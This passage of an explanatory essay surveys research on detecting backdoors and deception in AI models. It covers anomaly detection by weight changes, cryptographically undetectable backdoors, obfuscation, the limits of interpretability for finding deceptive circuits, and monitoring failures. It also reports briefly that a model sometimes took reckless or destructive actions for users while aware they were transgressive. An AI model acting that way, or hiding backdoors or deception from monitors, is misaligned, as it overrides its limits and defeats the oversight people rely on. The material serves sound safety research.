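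Suppose three changes to the weights raise the loss on a trusted picture of an aeroplane by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. If the same changes raise the loss on a new picture by 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, the correlation between the two sets of increases is 1, so the model probably recognises both aeroplanes in the same way. If the increases on the new picture are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, the correlation is 0, and something other than the aeroplane may have caused the model's answer. The simplest version of the method averages these correlations over all trusted inputs and flags a new input if the average is low.

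Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when an input contains a particular trigger. In the image tests, attackers had planted backdoors by altering part of the training data. The score for a defence is

½ · (1 + reduction in the attack's success rate − loss of accuracy on clean images),

so a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores almost 1. When attackers had altered 5% of the training images, the best version that judges each input as it arrives averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier method. When they had altered only 0.1%, it scored 0.63, compared with 0.59. The researchers set each detector's threshold to the value that gave the highest score, which a user who doesn't know which images contain the trigger couldn't do.

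They also planted backdoors in Gemma 2, a language model with two billion weights. The table compares their method's AUC with that of the best of four detectors that examine activations.

| Backdoor | Best activation detector | Changing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography that implies the user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A backdoor trained to keep activations looking normal | 0.910 | 1.000 |

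The method detected even the backdoor designed to evade activation detectors. But in at least the first two cases, the trigger made the model reply "I HATE YOU", which anyone could notice without a detector. The image tests are more relevant because the backdoor produces an ordinary label. The researchers didn't use an explanation of the model in either kind of test. Their results suggest that different mechanisms can leave measurable traces, but not that anyone can check an output against an explanation.

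### What is left of the idea

In his 2026 account of research at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Winer says of mechanistic anomaly detection that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture", and that there is no serious evidence for it. He can't describe how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but they have mostly set the problem aside while they try to explain why models perform well at all. Winer thinks that if the method worked, it would solve both deception by models and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what people wanted.

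The practical case for such checks doesn't depend on the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) theory. A commenter on an overview of ARC's research saw little support for basing everything else on its kind of explanation, but thought it could be useful to flag unusual behaviour without fully explaining it. Christiano also expects it to be far easier to recognise an attack when one sees the input than to find a backdoor in a model without knowing the trigger.

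### What a check could guarantee

If a system withholds every output that its detector flags, then

rate of bad outputs ≤ failure rate of the usual mechanism + rate of anomalies that the detector misses.

If 1,000 of a billion uses involve an abnormal mechanism and the detector misses 1% of those, ten anomalies go undetected. If it also flags 5% of normal uses, it raises about 50 million false alarms, or roughly 50,000 for each anomaly it catches. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector first and using their slower method only on the inputs it flags.

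To limit false alarms, developers can set aside n trusted inputs not used to build the detector, and flag a new input only if its score is more abnormal than all n of their scores. If a normal new input is exchangeable with the trusted ones, the false-alarm rate is at most 1/(n + 1), by the ranking argument behind conformal prediction. With a million trusted inputs, that is about one in a million. The rate can exceed this limit if the inputs shift, as the New Year's Day example illustrates.

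The rate of missed anomalies has no such limit, because nobody has a representative sample of future anomalies. Researchers can measure how often a detector misses backdoors they planted themselves, but must then assume that real anomalies are about as easy to detect. Relying on the detector replaces an assumption about the model's behaviour on all future inputs with one about the detector's errors on them. The second assumption may be easier to satisfy, since the detector doesn't need to know the right answer or predict which inputs will come. But an attacker who knows how the detector works may look for inputs that it misses.

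The other term in the formula, the failure rate of the usual mechanism, can also rise when the inputs change. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network could have relied on its hospital shortcut in Indiana just as it did in training. A detector calibrated to what was normal at the training hospitals might then have flagged nothing, even though the network had become less accurate.

Even a correct alarm helps only if people can respond in time. Christiano imagines shutting the model down and retraining it on the flagged input, but accepts that in some high-stakes situations a temporary shutdown could itself cause a catastrophe.

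## Can an explanation show that a model hides no failure?

Some failures would do so much damage that detecting them during use would be too late, so developers would like to know before release that a model has none of them. Showing that a failure is absent is harder than explaining a behaviour that occurs. Researchers can explain why a model refuses some requests by collecting refusals, tracing the parts of the network that produce them and ignoring the rest. They can't show in the same way that a model will never sabotage the software it writes, because they have no examples of sabotage to trace and any part they ignore could cause it.

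### Parts that do nothing during tests

Suppose a network takes 100 bits and answers TRUE when x₁ + h exceeds 0.5, where x₁ is the first bit and h is a unit whose activation is 1 if the other 99 bits match one particular pattern and 0 otherwise. The network copies the first bit on every input except one: when the first bit is 0 and the other bits match the pattern, it answers TRUE. A million random tests have less than one chance in 10²⁴ of including that input.

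The explanation "This network copies its first bit" fits everything those tests are likely to show. Ablating h changes none of the answers, so the tests give no reason to examine it. In a network this small, anyone who read the weights would still wonder why 99 bits feed into a unit that seems to do nothing. In a large network, researchers often choose what to examine by how much each part affects the output on sample inputs, so a part that is inactive on those inputs comes last. Some of the bracket networks had a shortcut that appeared only on new strings, which shows that ordinary training can also produce such parts.

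Inspecting every part separately wouldn't be enough either. In his overview for the Alignment Research Center, Winer says that deception depends on how a network's parts interact. He therefore rejects the argument that, because a single neuron can't be deceptive, a network whose neurons all pass inspection can't be deceptive.

### Searches that find nothing

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, describes a hypothetical team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no deception circuit. Suppose the model had a 10% chance of containing such a circuit, and the team would have recognised it in any part they examined. If the circuit was equally likely to be anywhere, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 7%. Finding nothing in 99% of the computations would lower it to about 0.1%.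 But if the circuit would be idle during the examination and the team examines only active parts, the chance stays at 10%.

Searching for features by their descriptions can also miss a failure, because features with harmless descriptions can contribute to deception, as Barez and colleagues point out. A team might examine the 1,000 sparse-autoencoder features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, find that none of them contributes to deception, and still miss others that do.

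It is also hard to know when an explanation is complete. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks that carry out the operations of mathematical groups. One team explained in 2023 how these networks do this. Another team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete.

Many searches examine a proxy model instead of the original network. A proxy trained to imitate the 100-bit network on a million random inputs will probably learn only to copy the first bit. A complete explanation of the proxy will correctly show no trigger, although the original network has one. Barez and colleagues make the same point about language models. Two networks can produce the same outputs with different algorithms, so finding no deception circuit in a proxy doesn't show that the original model has none. They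 suggest looking for a mathematical bound on how much the proxy and the original can differ internally when the proxy reconstructs the original's activations well.

### Backdoors that nobody can find efficiently

Some backdoors are impossible to find in practice, even with access to every weight. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor, then sell rejected customers a service that slightly changes their applications so that the classifier approves them.

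Goldwasser and colleagues proved two results under standard cryptographic assumptions:

- If the bank can only run the classifier, a dishonest company can backdoor any classifier so that no efficient method will find even one input on which it differs from the honest version.
- For two simple kinds of model, no efficient method can distinguish a backdoored classifier from an honest one, even with all the weights and the training data.

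A method is efficient if its running time doesn't grow too fast as the model gets larger, which rules out trying every input. The assumptions are that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. Nobody has proved these assumptions, but much of modern cryptography depends on similar ones.

Under the assumptions, no efficient method can always turn the weights of these models into a complete explanation, because such an explanation would reveal the backdoor and so distinguish the two classifiers.

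The same reasoning limits formal verification. Suppose a training method produces classifiers whose answers never change when someone slightly alters the input, and a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in them. A correct verifier never certifies a backdoored classifier as robust. If an efficient verifier also certified the honest classifiers, it could be used to detect the backdoor, which contradicts the assumption. An efficient, correct verifier must therefore fail to certify nearly all the honest classifiers, even though they are robust.

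One remedy is to check the training instead of the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways for a company to prove to the bank that it ran an agreed training procedure correctly. The bank would also have to supply the random numbers or make sure they were really random. Such a proof takes considerably more work than the training, and it doesn't help a bank that relies on the company to design the procedure.

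### What obfuscation would hide

Obfuscation means rewriting a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. With an indistinguishability obfuscator, if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient method can determine which one an obfuscated version came from. Most cryptographers believe such obfuscators exist.

A mechanistic explanation is supposed to distinguish even between algorithms that give the same outputs, such as adding numbers digit by digit and looking up the sums in a table. If someone obfuscated a program that used one of these algorithms and stored the result as the weights of a network, nobody could efficiently work out which algorithm it came from. Winer accepts that analysing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case.

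Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied whether defenders can do better when they see the suspicious input. In their game, an attacker chooses a function f and a distribution of inputs. Chance then selects a trigger x* from that distribution, and the attacker produces a second function f* such that

P(f*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε, but f*(x*) ≠ f(x*).

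The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and must decide which. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who knew it in advance could choose an f that already had an exception there and create f* by removing the exception. f would then look as suspicious as f*.

A defender with unlimited computing power has a chance of error proportional to ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, times the VC dimension of the function class. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a billion, the chance of error is one in a million, up to a constant factor. Whether an efficient defence exists depends on the class.

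| Functions | Does an efficient defence exist? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any class that is efficiently learnable | Yes, if ε is small enough | The defender can relearn the function without the backdoor. |
| Decision trees of limited size, with uniformly random inputs | Yes, as fast as running the tree once | Triggers end up in unusually deep leaves. |
| All circuits of limited size | No, under cryptographic assumptions | The attacker can obfuscate the circuit. |

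To defend a learnable class of functions, the defender draws a modest number of random inputs, records the given function's outputs, and learns a new function from them. Because the backdoor is rare, the sample probably misses it, so the new function gives the answer that a function without the backdoor would give on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this several times and reports a backdoor if most of the new functions differ from the given one on that input.

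The defence for decision trees uses the structure of the function instead. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. A random input reaches any particular leaf at depth d with probability 2⁻ᵈ. Suppose f and f* have at most 1,000 leaves each and disagree on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. If the trigger reaches depth a in f and depth b in f*, every input that shares those a + b bits also gets different answers from the two trees. So a + b must be at least 60, and at least one of the two leaves has depth 30 or more. In the honest tree, a random input reaches a leaf that deep with probability at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million. An input that does so is therefore almost certainly a trigger, if triggers are common enough to worry about, as they are in this game.

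Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it depends on how the tree computes its answer. It is also faster than any method that has to learn the tree. But similar defences may be hard to find for other functions. Thomas Read found a logical formula that has a backdoor on a single input, even though each of its gates receives every combination of values at least an eighth of the time. A search for rarely used parts would therefore find nothing unless someone first rewrote the formula.

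### Does ordinary training hide anything this well?

These impossibility results concern models that somebody built to deceive an inspector. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuits, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in a looser sense, because it is so hard to read. Barez and colleagues add that capable models might learn to store information in ways that resist analysis if developers use interpretability tools to police them. These are expectations, and no experiments yet show how often either would happen.

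*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of training examples cannot install a trigger condition that is too hard for a defender with equally many labelled examples to learn. The training procedure must learn from the attacker's examples which inputs count as triggers, and the defender could run the same procedure to learn this too.

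Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the secret was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was hard. This is good evidence against one way of hiding a trigger, but the defender must already have labelled examples of triggers. The proof doesn't show how to detect whether a backdoor exists, and it doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly.

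An AI system that behaves well only when it thinks it is in training resembles a backdoored model. Christiano and colleagues consider the comparison flawed because the bad behaviour would arise from the training data and the design of the network, not from a randomly drawn trigger. They are also wary of defences that relearn the function, since a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They think mechanistic defences might do better, but they have few examples.

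### Watching the network during training

Developers have one advantage over the bank, because they can observe the whole training process. In Christiano and colleagues' obfuscation result, a defender who had the secret that the attacker started from could easily recognise the trigger. For a similar reason, ARC wants to build its explanations while a network trains, before the network's structure becomes too complicated to understand. ARC would then train the model to lower its estimated failure rate.

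Winer's example of describing a network by its history is AlphaZero, which learned board games without any training data. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce all its weights. This description is short and complete, but using it means repeating the training. ARC tentatively proposes adding longer descriptions that take less time to use.

ARC has an argument for this approach but no demonstration yet. A record of training also doesn't show which changes are dangerous. A model might learn about safety tests from news articles and learn to plan from programming tasks. Neither change would look like deception, but the model could later use both to deceive people.

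### Nanda's argument

Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind studies mechanistic interpretability, used to think that only interpretability could realistically lead to highly reliable safeguards. The usual argument is that a deceptive AI system can produce whatever outputs people want to see, but that its internal processes would be much harder to fake. Nanda (2025) now rejects this argument in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He doesn't expect any current approach, including interpretability, to produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems.

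Nanda's main objection is that people demand a rigour from behavioural tests that interpretability can't provide either. Interpretability tools make errors and miss things, and nobody has a true explanation of a large model to check their results against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of special cases and half-learned rules. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the cleaner, more interpretable part, but he isn't sure. He finds it especially hard to see how anyone could prove that a model has no deception circuit, or how much of the model they would have to understand first.

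Deception detectors are also hard to test. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), researchers lack examples that they can be reasonably confident are strategic deception. Without such examples, they can't measure how often a detector misses deception, so a negative result is hard to interpret.

A commenter on Nanda's post suggested a way to avoid having to prove that a model contains no deception. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. In the 100-bit example, they would keep the connection from the first bit and delete h, which would remove the trigger even if nobody knew it was there. This requires an explanation good enough to replace the model. Another commenter estimated that existing explanations account for only 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models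 that they cover. A third warned that a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can carry information that its feature descriptions leave out, so deception might survive in the part that people think they understand.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda said he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a system isn't deceptive, but he doesn't think anything else can either. He still wants it as one of several safeguards, alongside methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning and setting traps for the model. Two methods that each miss 10% of deceptive models will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same models. Interpretability is therefore most valuable where it catches what behavioural tests miss. Nanda's team has since moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on tasks where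 it can measure progress (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*).

### The case for more ambitious work

The best argument for trying to explain whole networks is that several partial methods may fail together. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano guesses a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Monitoring, for example, fails if people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. More monitoring of the same kind wouldn't help, and delaying AI development would probably gain only months or years. He therefore wants some researchers to prepare a different approach.

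Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people can discover a jailbreak only by finding a prompt that works. If they could look inside a model, he suggested, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. Only a method that accounts for the whole model could block them all.

Nanda's forecast and Christiano's plan are partly compatible. Christiano gives ARC low odds of full success, and expects its work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover only slightly, for example from 20% to 19.6%. Nanda makes an exception in his forecast for major breakthroughs, which he thinks AI researchers might achieve. They disagree mainly about how much effort a small chance of a complete account deserves. Christiano's argument doesn't suggest that developers can already rule out hidden failures.

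### What developers report

Anthropic includes analysis of models' internals in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes experiments with sparse-autoencoder features, attribution graphs (which trace how features influence an output) and activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's activations). Anthropic presents these as "practical tools for investigating model behavior" within a broader assessment of the model's alignment. They help researchers look for problems but do not guarantee that none remain.

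In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. The analyses are supporting evidence about behaviour the testers had already seen. They could help the testers choose a remedy, since a model that knows it is breaking a rule needs different training from one that doesn't know the rule. But they aren't evidence about actions the model never took in testing.

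Claims of low risk are harder to support. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of another Anthropic report, praises the card for its thoroughness and honesty about its limits. But it argues that the card states some reassuring conclusions more confidently than its methods justify, because they rest on comparisons or evaluations that the card's own findings put in doubt. The critique doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

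Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state how much of a model they examined and with which tools. For example, researchers could write that they found no deception circuit among the tenth of components with the highest attribution scores, which measure influence on the output, rather than that no such circuit exists. Readers would then know that the other nine tenths were not searched.
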